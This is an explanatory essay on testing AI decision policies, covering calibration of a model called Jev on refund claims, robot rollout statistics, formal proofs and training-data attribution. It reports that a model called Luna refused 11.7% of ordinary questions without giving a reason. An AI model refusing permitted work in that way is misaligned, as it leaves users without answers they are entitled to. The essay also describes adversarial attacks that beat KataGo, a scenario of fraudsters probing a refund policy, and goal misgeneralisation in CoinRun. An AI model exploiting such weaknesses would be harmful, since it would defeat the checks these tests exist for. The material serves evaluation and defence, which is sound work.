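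On 500 such tickets, Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% across faithful paraphrases of this rule. Wordings written to mislead lowered accuracy further. A shop that tests only one wording may therefore find Jev excellent or mediocre by chance.

Jev was also underconfident on nearly all of the questions that Sharma and colleagues tested in detail. To measure this, they used temperature scaling, which adjusts all probabilities with a single number T:

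p_i′ = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A T below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and a T above 1 brings them closer together. The best T for Jev on ticket priority was 0.66. On a question with two options, this T would turn 0.85 into 0.93, enough to move the refund claim from refusal to payment. But the shop can't simply reuse this value, because the best T differed between questions, and Jev was overconfident on one about the intent behind a message.

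The most worrying result came when Sharma and colleagues deleted the account type from the tickets, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A calibrated model would give each a probability of about 0.5, but Jev gave the level it rated most likely 0.89 on average. Kev, a family of open models with the same interface, gave between 0.28 and 0.51. Jev's confidence is too low on many questions it gets right, and can be far too high when the input doesn't determine the answer.

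When a policy is underconfident, acting on its probabilities can be worse than taking its top answer. In one test, the penalty was 2 per level for rating a ticket too low and 1 per level for rating it too high. Suppose a ticket belongs at level 2 and Jev gives 0.6 to level 2 and 0.4 to level 3. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for choosing level 2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for choosing level 3, so a program that minimises the expected penalty picks the wrong level. Over 10,000 tickets, this method would have incurred a total penalty of 2,300 with Jev's probabilities, compared with 1,080 for taking Jev's top answer. With phishing emails, where the penalty for missing an attack equalled that for 20 false alarms, the program flagged 498 of 500 emails.

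Less accurate models can benefit from the same method, which cut the cost for the medium-sized Kev model from 8,980 to 5,000. In *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), which has different tasks and costs, using all the probabilities from TypeSafe AI's model cut the average cost of one kind of decision from 0.195 to 0.097. The shop has to calculate both costs on its own claims.

### Known probabilities and related questions

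Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, generated 365 questions in which the text determines the exact probability that a statement is true, for instance through counts or Bayes' rule. Jev's probabilities were off by 0.08 on average when it answered yes or no, and by 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False", mostly because it gave "True" too much probability. Deußer and colleagues found the reverse, so the shop can't assume that one type of question is safer than another.

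Porcedda suggests that Jev has a third answer, "uncertain", which it drops when the only options are "True" and "False". This fits the pattern of errors, though other explanations might too. A correction based on this idea changes a stated probability of 0.632 to 0.400. If an error has a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person has a loss of 45, the program should treat the statement as true at 0.632 (expected loss 36.8) and as false at 0.400 (expected loss 40). However, Porcedda fitted the correction to these particular questions, which involve the kind of arithmetic that TypeSafe AI advises callers to do in code.

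A reviewer can also check a model's probabilities against each other, without knowing the right answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Over 480 pairs, their sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between identical requests would explain. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.293 when the researchers read its probabilities from the next token and 0.122 when it wrote them out. In 32 pairs, both of Jev's probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, so a program using 0.5 as its cutoff would have accepted both a statement and its negation, or rejected both. When exactly one of three labels applied, Jev's three yes/no probabilities added up to 1.14 rather than 1.

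A model's probabilities can be well calibrated and still contradict each other. Suppose half of all claims are valid, and a model outputs 0.5 every time for the question "Is the claim valid?" Those outputs are calibrated. For the question "Is the claim invalid?", it outputs 1 for every invalid claim and 0 for every valid one, which is also calibrated. But the two probabilities for each claim should add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.5 for invalid claims and 0.5 for valid ones.

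Consistency alone is weak evidence that a policy's probabilities can be acted on. In *JevBench* (2026), 21 decision models averaged 71.7 on tests of whether their probabilities were consistent with one another, while a dummy that gave every option the same probability scored 89.4.

### Changes that should not matter

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev classic experiments on human judgment. Its chosen answers were mostly good, but its probabilities often moved for no good reason. When Jev had to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the average probability it gave the gamble by 34 points, although it still nearly always chose the certain outcome. Somebody who looks only at the choices would miss this shift, but it might affect a program that acts when a probability crosses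 a threshold. Jev also recommended slightly longer sentences for the same shoplifter after reading about a dice roll of 12 than after a roll of 2 (6.8 months versus 6.3).

The order of the options can also matter. In one task, the share of answers that favoured the programme that reduced harm more fell from 99.6% to 65.6% when the researchers reversed the list. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that overall accuracy may hold steady after a reordering even though the model gets some cases wrong that it previously got right. Taking a majority vote over several orders corrected few of Jev's errors.

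Sometimes more than one option is correct, for example when a shop could fairly offer either a repair or an exchange. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that Jev, Liquid's d1 and GPT-6 Luna divide the probability very unevenly among such options. This can affect any rule that uses a threshold, as *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) points out. Luna also refused to answer 11.7% of the lists and questions without giving a reason, so a program that uses it needs a rule for refusals.

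*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested a newer version, Jev 1.14, on 45 image datasets. Its accuracy averaged 80.1%, excluding tasks that required drawing a box around an object, and its ECE averaged 4.5%. Putting the answer options into an image while leaving the question as text nearly tripled the error rate among Jev's most confident answers but barely changed its average overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which is meant to reduce calibration error, raised Jev's ECE on one group of datasets from 2.6% to 6.3%.

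The researchers also chose confidence cutoffs that kept errors at 5% on some datasets, but when they applied those cutoffs to a dataset they had left out, the error rate was often above 5%. A cutoff that worked on another company's photos is therefore only a first guess for the shop's photos.

### Why the studies disagree

Deußer and colleagues call Jev's choice probabilities well calibrated, while Sharma and colleagues find its errors well above the floor on most questions. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Jev's error is small but the large sample makes it easy to detect. With 279,925 answers, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE below 0.003. Jev's is 0.028, roughly ten times that floor or more.

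Jev was overconfident on most of the public choice datasets but underconfident on most of the new questions. Wrong labels could explain part of this difference. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.97. Measured against exact labels, it is underconfident by 2 points. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it appears to be right only about 94% of the time, and so overconfident by about 3 points. People labelled many of the public datasets, and the emotion labels came from hashtags, whereas Sharma and colleagues calculated their labels from the rule.

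Another possible reason is contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. Suppose a model saw 60% of a test in training, and on those questions it assigns its answers a probability of 0.98 and gets 99% right. On the rest it assigns 0.85 and gets 70% right. The ECE on the whole test is about 0.07, but on new questions it would be 0.15. Contamination can make a model look both more accurate and better calibrated than it will be in use.

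One possible sign of contamination is Jev's unexplained strength in exam calculations. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the others. Qwen did worse on the calculations, getting 74.7% of them right and 83.0% of the others. When Deußer and colleagues moved the correct answers to different letters, Jev's accuracy stayed the same. When they hid the question and showed only the options, its accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. So Jev hadn't just memorised letters or sets of options, but it may have memorised questions together with their answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would show whether it had, which Deußer and colleagues leave for later work.

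Imperatrice and colleagues made a similar change to a famous problem in which people often judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and be an activist than to have the job at all, which is impossible. Jev answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times, but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further problems of this kind, 54% of its responses were wrong.

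The mismatch in labels seems to explain the disagreement about calibration better than contamination does. Contamination would tend to hide overconfidence, but Jev was mostly underconfident on the new questions.

Newly generated questions also have a weakness, because they come from templates. Of Sharma and colleagues' 500 phishing emails, 273 also appeared word for word among 6,000 they generated separately for training. After they removed the duplicates, a small model trained on the remaining texts answered every question correctly. Real refund claims are far messier, so the shop can't learn from either study how Jev would do on them.

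### The order of checks for a new use

The shop should first write down what each error and each review by a clerk costs, and calculate its thresholds from those figures. Then it needs several hundred of its own claims with audited outcomes, preferably newer than the model so that they can't have been in the model's training data. It should set half of them aside for a final test.

The next step is to settle the wording, because changing a question later also changes the probabilities. The shop can write five or six versions of each question, test each with the options in different orders, and keep a version that does well in every order. If accuracy varies as much between versions as it did for Jev on ticket priority, the question is probably too complicated, and the shop should split it up, as TypeSafe AI advises.

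The shop should then delete the deciding fact from some claims, such as the delivery date or the photo, and see whether the probability moves towards 50%. If it doesn't, the program has to check for missing information before it calls the model. The shop should also ask a few questions in both their original and negated forms, and check that the two probabilities add up to about 100%.

Calibration is worth measuring only after that, separately for each question and against the floor for a sample of that size. The claims near the threshold matter most. Even if 98% of all claims scored above 0.9 are valid, those between 0.90 and 0.93 may be valid only 80% of the time. Paying those claims would then cost an average of 18 euros each, compared with 8 for refusing them.

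The shop can now compare the total cost of three programs: one that follows the model's top answer, one that uses the calculated threshold, and one that uses a threshold tuned on the first half of the claims. It should choose the cheapest and check the result on the half it set aside. If the tuned threshold is also the cheapest there, the shop can use it even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

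These results apply to one version of the model and one mix of claims. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of Jev and the open model Laya, recommends rechecking the threshold in every period in which a change makes the model worse. To notice such a change, the shop has to keep auditing a random sample of claims. With an open model, the shop can at least decide when the version changes, and it may not have to give up accuracy. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), open language models with simple extra training matched Jev's average accuracy on seven public datasets, though contamination could have affected those results too.

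## Running trials and searching for failures

Old recordings are little use for judging a new policy for the robot arm, so the warehouse has to put objects in the bin, run the policy and count the successes. These counts are easy to overrate, because the results of a few dozen rollouts are consistent with a wide range of success rates, and the rollouts may not include any situations in which the policy fails badly.

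### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose the arm picks up its object in 5 of 10 rollouts. Its true success rate is the share it would reach in an endless series of such rollouts. With n rollouts and an observed rate p̂, a 95% interval for the true rate is roughly

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated tasks for testing robot policies, gives the margin of error for a success rate near 50% as about 30 percentage points either way with 10 rollouts and 10 points with 100. So 5 successes in 10 could come from a policy that succeeds a fifth of the time or four-fifths of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts.

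| Rollouts | Margin near 50% success | Margin near 90% success | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | ±19 points | 26% |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±8 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points | 0.3% |

The simple formula breaks down at the extremes. If all 10 rollouts succeed, it gives a margin of zero. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a review of research on robot hands, uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

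(2n·p̂ + z² ± z·√(4n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

For 10 successes in 10 rollouts, this gives a range from 72% to 100%.

Both formulas assume that the rollouts are independent samples of the situations the approver cares about. If the warehouse tests ten jars ten times each, it learns a lot about those jars but much less about the next delivery. Abuelsamen calculates that supporting a claim about new objects with a margin of 10 points requires testing about 93 different objects, however often the arm tries each one.

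Comparing two policies also takes many rollouts. If the old version succeeds in 12 of 20 and the new one in 16 of 20, chance could easily explain the difference. Testing both versions on the same objects in the same positions helps, because then only the cases in which one succeeds and the other fails matter. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 of these paired trials are usually enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate if the versions disagree in 30% of them. The better version would succeed in about 14 of the roughly 17 disagreements.

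Scoring partial progress can save even more work. Abuelsamen cites research in which establishing a difference took 80 rollouts when each was scored as a success or failure, but only 18 with graded scores. However, graded scores can mislead a warehouse, because a policy that carries the jar nearly all the way to the box and then drops it would score well.

### Rare harms

A run without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the policy fails with probability p in each rollout, it gets through n rollouts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we set this to 5%:

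(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the arm moves 300 jars without breaking any, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it breaks no more than about 1 in 100. If it moves 5,000 jars a day, it could still break about 50 of them.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher, the car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the car's actual fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. No company can drive that far before release, especially since the count starts again whenever engineers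 retrain the software. Direct evidence on deaths therefore has to come from the accident records of cars already in use.

The warehouse can sometimes reduce the number of trials it needs by testing the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose a worker's hand is in the bin during one grasp in 10,000. If the warehouse puts a rubber hand in the bin for 3,000 rollouts and the arm never touches it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of contact when a hand is present. Across all grasps, the limit is 1 in 10 million. Supporting the same limit through ordinary operation would take 30 million grasps without contact, or more than nine years at ten seconds per grasp.

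This shortcut also assumes that the rubber hand looks and moves enough like a real one, and that the estimate of one grasp in 10,000 is right. If workers start reaching into the bin more often because the arm seems safe, the risk rises even though the policy hasn't changed.

### How researchers test robots now

Much of the published evidence comes from small tests. Abuelsamen's review covers 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered hands. Of the 89 with real-robot experiments, 19 omit the number of trials. Among the 39 that give the number of trials per condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Definitions of success also differ. One paper requires the hand to hold the object above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation.

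These counts are a little uncertain. Abuelsamen reviewed the papers alone, with the help of a language model, and acknowledges that a number missed in the review looks the same as one the paper never gave.

The TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute used a much stricter method in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) to test whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. For each real test, the operator arranged the objects until the camera picture matched a stored image, then ran every policy from that same starting scene, in random order and without knowing which was which. The random order kept changes in the afternoon light from consistently favouring one policy. The team ran 50 rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition, 1,800 in all. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of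 the real rollouts and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success results.

An approver could copy nearly all of this, but should be wary of the success rates. The TRI team aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, because differences are easiest to see at that rate. It also avoided changes in conditions that made many rollouts fail. Those choices are sensible for comparing training methods, but for approval, the warehouse should test with objects from its own deliveries and include the conditions it expects to be hardest.

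Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, gave up fixed tasks altogether. Evaluators at seven institutions chose their own scenes and instructions. They ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were, scored each one's progress and said which they preferred. From 612 such comparisons among seven policies, the researchers estimated a strength θ for each policy. In the basic version of their method, the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

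P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A more elaborate version also allows for the difficulty of the task.

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The ranking from paired comparisons was closer to this full ranking than the result of a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was. This check slightly favors the paired comparisons, because the full ranking came from the same scenes. But the variety of tasks is valuable, since no single laboratory would have thought of them all.

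The warehouse can't learn from a ranking whether the best policy is good enough. Atreya and colleagues also point out that their design makes it hard to change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, so it is a poor way to find out why a policy fails. Abuelsamen adds that they report no confidence intervals.

### Correcting many simulated rollouts with a few real ones

A simulator can run thousands of rollouts overnight, but its results may be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones.

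Developers often defend a simulator by showing that it ranks policies correctly. Yang and colleagues found that their simulator put four policies in the same order as RoboArena did, though two unrelated rankings of four policies would match by chance one time in 24. The company X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for its own simulator in *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). Even a perfect correlation wouldn't guarantee that the success rates are right. A simulator that overstates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points still ranks the policies correctly.

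Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real rollouts to measure the simulator's error and subtract it from the simulated result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied it to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The warehouse would apply it as follows, using invented numbers.

1. It draws 2,100 cases, each an object in a certain position, from the kinds of cases it expects in use. It builds a simulated copy of each and runs the policy on all of them. The policy succeeds in 85%.
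2. It picks 100 of the cases at random and runs those with the real arm as well. Both the real and the simulated attempt succeed in 77 cases, only the simulated one in 9, only the real one in 1, and neither in 13.
3. For each of these pairs, it subtracts the simulated result from the real one, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The average difference is (1 − 9)/100 = −0.08, so the simulator is too generous by about 8 points.
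4. It adds this difference to the simulated average and gets 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77.

As a formula, with Y for real results, f for simulated ones, n pairs and M simulated cases in all, this is

estimate = (1/M) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The 100 real rollouts alone would have given 78%, with a margin of about 8 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 6 points. The warehouse would have needed roughly 170 real rollouts to get that margin without the simulator.

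The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual cases. With plenty of simulated rollouts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences Y − f, so the method helps only if these vary less than the real results do. If σ_real and σ_sim are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results and ρ is the correlation between them, the condition is

σ_real² + σ_sim² − 2ρ·σ_real·σ_sim < σ_real², or ρ > σ_sim / (2σ_real)

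If both vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5. In the invented example it is about 0.69.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. Adding more simulated rollouts can't fix this, because the benefit is limited by how well the paired real and simulated scores correlate.

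Savings of a fifth or a quarter are modest compared with the work of building an accurate simulator, so the method makes most sense for a warehouse that already has one. The simulated cases must also come from the same mix as the real ones. The study could only approximate this, because its extra simulated objects came from a public library rather than the real collection.

### What an average hides

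The policies trained on many tasks did better on average in the Toyota tests. But when one had to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the arm never left its starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts. Listing results task by task is enough to reveal a weakness like that, but it's much harder to find weaknesses in situations that nobody thought to test.

One example comes from Go, where KataGo was the strongest publicly available program in 2022. It had learned by playing against itself, and even without search, its network played about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacker networks solely to beat it. They froze KataGo and had the attacker play against it repeatedly, learning only from the attacker's side of the games. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but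 couldn't read its parameters.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a new attacker.

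| KataGo's defence | Positions it searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing rule | None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The new attacker beat it by letting it build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo didn't predict. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. Yet the attackers play so badly that amateurs beat them. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents can't reveal such a weakness.

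Wang and colleagues found that KataGo remained vulnerable to the attack after training on games against their attacker. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended version in most games, usually with another variant of the ring.

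People who want money from the refund shop can learn from the policy's responses much as the attackers do, because every claim they send shows them how it responds. Suppose the policy pays any claim with a certain kind of doctored photo, and one claim in 1,000 has such a photo. These claims hardly affect the error rate in a trial. But once the method spreads, it might turn up in one claim in ten, and the trial's error rate would then be far too low.

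The shop should therefore pay some testers to invent false claims, with a bonus for each one the policy accepts. The number of attempts before the first success roughly measures how hard the policy is to fool. After the shop fixes a weakness, the testers should repeat the old tricks and look for new ones, since the Go defences mostly failed against new attackers.

A deliberate search can find the warehouse arm's weak spots faster than random trials, even though nobody is trying to fool the arm. Yang and colleagues varied one condition at a time on two simple simulated tasks. The best policy succeeded in at least 90% of rollouts under every change of lighting, but in only 60% when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. Warehouse staff who know this can check the camera mount every morning.

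Neither kind of search produces a failure rate. If testers find ten ways to break the policy, the approver still has to estimate how often each will come up, and if they find none, they may not have searched well enough.

### When the policy has learned a different goal

A policy can also pass every trial because it has learned something that merely coincides with what its developers intended. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to play well. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

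This is called goal misgeneralisation: the policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. It is harder to notice than ordinary incompetence because the policy still acts skilfully. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level had always earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour learning one goal over the other. More trials of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem. After a million levels without a failure, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below three in a million, but only for levels with the coin at the end.

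To find such a problem, testers need to separate things that always went together in training. If the jar was the tallest object in every demonstration, they should put it next to a taller carton and see which one the arm picks up. If nearly all valid refund claims in the records included a receipt, they should add receipts to claims for undamaged goods. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when the coin was placed randomly in even a few percent of the training levels.

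The hard part is choosing which two features to separate. In CoinRun the choice is obvious afterwards, but thousands of features occur together in a set of warehouse videos. Some clues appear even in successful rollouts. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot completed its task but also picked up an orange it should have left alone. If the warehouse records wrong grasps as well as final results, its operators may notice that the arm is following some other rule before that rule causes a failure.

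### What a formal proof can add

A formal proof covers every situation within stated limits, whereas trials check only some. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary).

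Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They checked this on 42 networks and proved it for all of them.

A proof about infinitely many inputs is possible because these networks have a simple structure. Each hidden unit computes max(0, x), so it is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of x. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is just a linear formula. For example, consider an invented network with one input x between 0 and 3 and two hidden units:

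y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2)

We can prove that y never exceeds 1 by checking three cases that together cover every possible input. If x is at most 1, both units are off and y = 0. If x is between 1 and 2, only the first unit is on and y = x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is above 2, both are on and y = (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which could be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex splits the problem into cases only when it has to, and rules out large groups of combinations at once. Faster methods calculate a range for each unit separately, but these ranges can be too wide. In the small example, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these methods show only that y is at most 2.

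If a property is false, a program like Reluplex can return an input that violates it, which an engineer can replay to see what went wrong. Katz and colleagues found such an input for one of the other properties they checked.

The best verification programs can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but at that size they mostly prove narrow claims, such as that very small changes to the pixels of one particular photo won't change the answer. Vision-language-action models typically have billions of parameters. Another obstacle is that someone has to write the property in terms of the network's inputs. "The other aircraft is straight ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but nobody can list the pixel values of every possible picture of a hand.

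Even for ACAS Xu, the proof doesn't show that the network prevents collisions. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy the property, although that turn might sometimes lead to a collision. The proof also covers only one piece of advice at a time, so it doesn't show that two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter, in which each turn changes the next input. It also doesn't show that the sensors measure distance correctly. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network that only just satisfies a property may violate it in practice.

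The warehouse and the shop can get more from proofs about the ordinary code around their policies. For example, a programmer can prove that the refund program never pays more than the price of the order and never pays twice for the same item, whatever probability the model returns. The proof is short and still holds when the shop replaces the model. These rules limit the shop's loss from a successful trick on each order, but a fraudster with 500 orders could still use the trick 500 times.

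## Comparing a decision with the cases the policy learned from

When a claim for a refurbished phone comes in, a reviewer can check whether the policy learned from similar cases and how those cases turned out. Logan's instance theory suggests this check. Trials can't provide this information because they average results over many cases.

### Finding similar cases

Researchers usually compare a new case with the training cases by their activations. They run the network once on every training case, save the activations of one layer, and find the saved activations closest to those of the new case. Comparing raw inputs works poorly because two photos of the same cracked screen may differ in nearly every pixel if the light has changed.

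Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, do this at every layer. They reason that if a network misclassifies a picture, one of its layers must have moved the picture away from others of its kind, so the labels of its neighbours should change between layers. For each possible answer j to an input x, they count the neighbours that have a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ_layers (number of the k nearest cases whose label is not j)

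To judge whether a count is high, the method calculates the same count for several hundred labelled cases from outside the training data, using their true labels. p_j is the share of these cases with a count of at least α(x, j). The method chooses the answer with the highest p_j. That value is the answer's credibility, and the answer's confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p_j. Low credibility means that the training data hardly supports any of the answers.

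In tests on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, the method was about as accurate as the network alone. But on unfamiliar inputs, such as distorted images and classes missing from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the network's own probabilities were between 20% and 50%. The method has to store activations from every layer for every training case, and an early layer can have tens of thousands of activations per case, so Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search.

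The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, needs only one layer, or any other way of measuring distance:

trust score = distance to the nearest case of any other class / distance to the nearest case of the predicted class

A score below 1 means the nearest case belongs to a different class from the predicted one. Before measuring, the method can drop the most isolated cases in each class, since these may be outliers.

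On five small datasets, the trust score was better than the model's own confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. On images it helped little or not at all, and the result for a set with 100 classes was essentially negative. It also added less as the classifier became more accurate. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines the similarity to neighbours in every class with the classifier's own probabilities.

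Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier on that input. But even the best possible classifier can be wrong if the input lacks the information needed to classify it correctly.

### Five neighbours of a refund claim

Suppose a customer requests a refund for a refurbished phone with a cracked screen, and the refund model gives the claim a 0.97 probability of being valid. The shop looks up the five audited claims whose activations in the last layer before the output are closest to this claim's. The figures in this example are invented.

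| Past claim | Distance | Audit result |
|---|---|---|
| New phone, cracked screen | 0.20 | Valid |
| New phone, cracked screen | 0.24 | Valid |
| Refurbished tablet, cracked screen | 0.30 | False |
| New phone, broken camera | 0.36 | Valid |
| New tablet, cracked screen | 0.40 | Valid |

Four of the five neighbours agree with the model, and the trust score is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. If the shop drops the refurbished tablet as an outlier and the next false claim is at a distance of 0.50, the score rises to 2.5.

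In a middle layer, a different five claims are nearest, and three of them were false. Across the two layers, 1 + 3 = 4 neighbours contradict "valid" and 4 + 2 = 6 contradict "false". Of 200 other audited claims, 16 had at least 4 neighbours that contradicted their true label, and 4 had at least 6. So p is 16/200 = 0.08 for "valid" and 4/200 = 0.02 for "false". Papernot and McDaniel's method also gives the label "valid", with a confidence of 98% but a credibility of only 8%. The confidence is high only because "false" fits even worse. The shop should probably send this claim to a clerk, although the model and both methods support paying it.

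The clerk might notice that only one of the five neighbours in the table was refurbished, and that it was the false one. None of the scores reflects this. Perhaps the difference between new and refurbished goods hardly mattered in training, so the network produces nearly the same activations for both. A claim for a refurbished phone would then have plenty of close neighbours and look familiar. I think this is the most serious weakness of neighbour checks, because the similarity measure misses the same differences that the policy misses.

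The shop can build a second list of neighbours from features its clerks choose, such as the product's condition and the customer's past claims, and check whether both lists favour the same decision. Jev's customers have to do something like this anyway, because they have no access to its activations or training data. The shop could search its own files using another model's activations, but the matches would be the shop's own past cases, which may differ from the cases Jev learned from.

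The neighbours' outcomes may also be due to luck. If 70% of claims of a certain kind are valid, a new claim of that kind will have five valid neighbours about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and will then look safer than it is. Undetected frauds make this worse, because they count as valid. For the robot arm, a demonstration in which the jar survived may contain a poor grip that happened to hold.

### Tracing a decision back to its training data

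A similar case need not be the cause of a decision. To find out whether a training case mattered, we could remove it, retrain the policy and see what changes, but with a million cases that would take a million rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained network. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of paying a certain claim, the estimated change in f from removing case z is

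(1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and n for the number of training cases. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the training loss on z changes with the parameters, and ∇f does the same for f. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how tightly the full training set constrains the parameters.

Suppose a model predicts a customer's loss as the average of five past losses: 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110 euros. Its only parameter is that average, θ = 50. If the training loss for a past loss z is (z − θ)²/2, then H is 1 and the gradient for the 110-euro case is 50 − 110 = −60. The formula predicts that removing this case changes the average by −60/5 = −12 euros. The actual change is −15 euros, because the other four losses average 35. The error shrinks as the number of cases grows.

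That assurance doesn't extend to neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. H is also far too large to calculate exactly for a big network, so researchers have to approximate it.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied influence functions to robots that learn from demonstrations. A robot succeeds or fails through a long series of actions, so they first estimate how much each step of a demonstration affects the probability of each action in a rollout. They then add up these action influences:

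influence of a demonstration = average over rollouts of (R/T) · Σ action influences

R is 1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed, and T is the number of steps. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. The correct pull was horizontal if nothing lay on top of the book and vertical if another book did. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull appeared more often with a white background. In the tests, which all had a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. A rival method, which learns to tell successful rollouts from failed ones, seemed to link failure to the upper book, because it was there in the failed rollouts. CUPID instead identified the demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull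 with a white background. After the researchers used CUPID to filter the data and retrained the policy, its success rate rose from 44% to 84%. Each rate comes from 25 rollouts, so both are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

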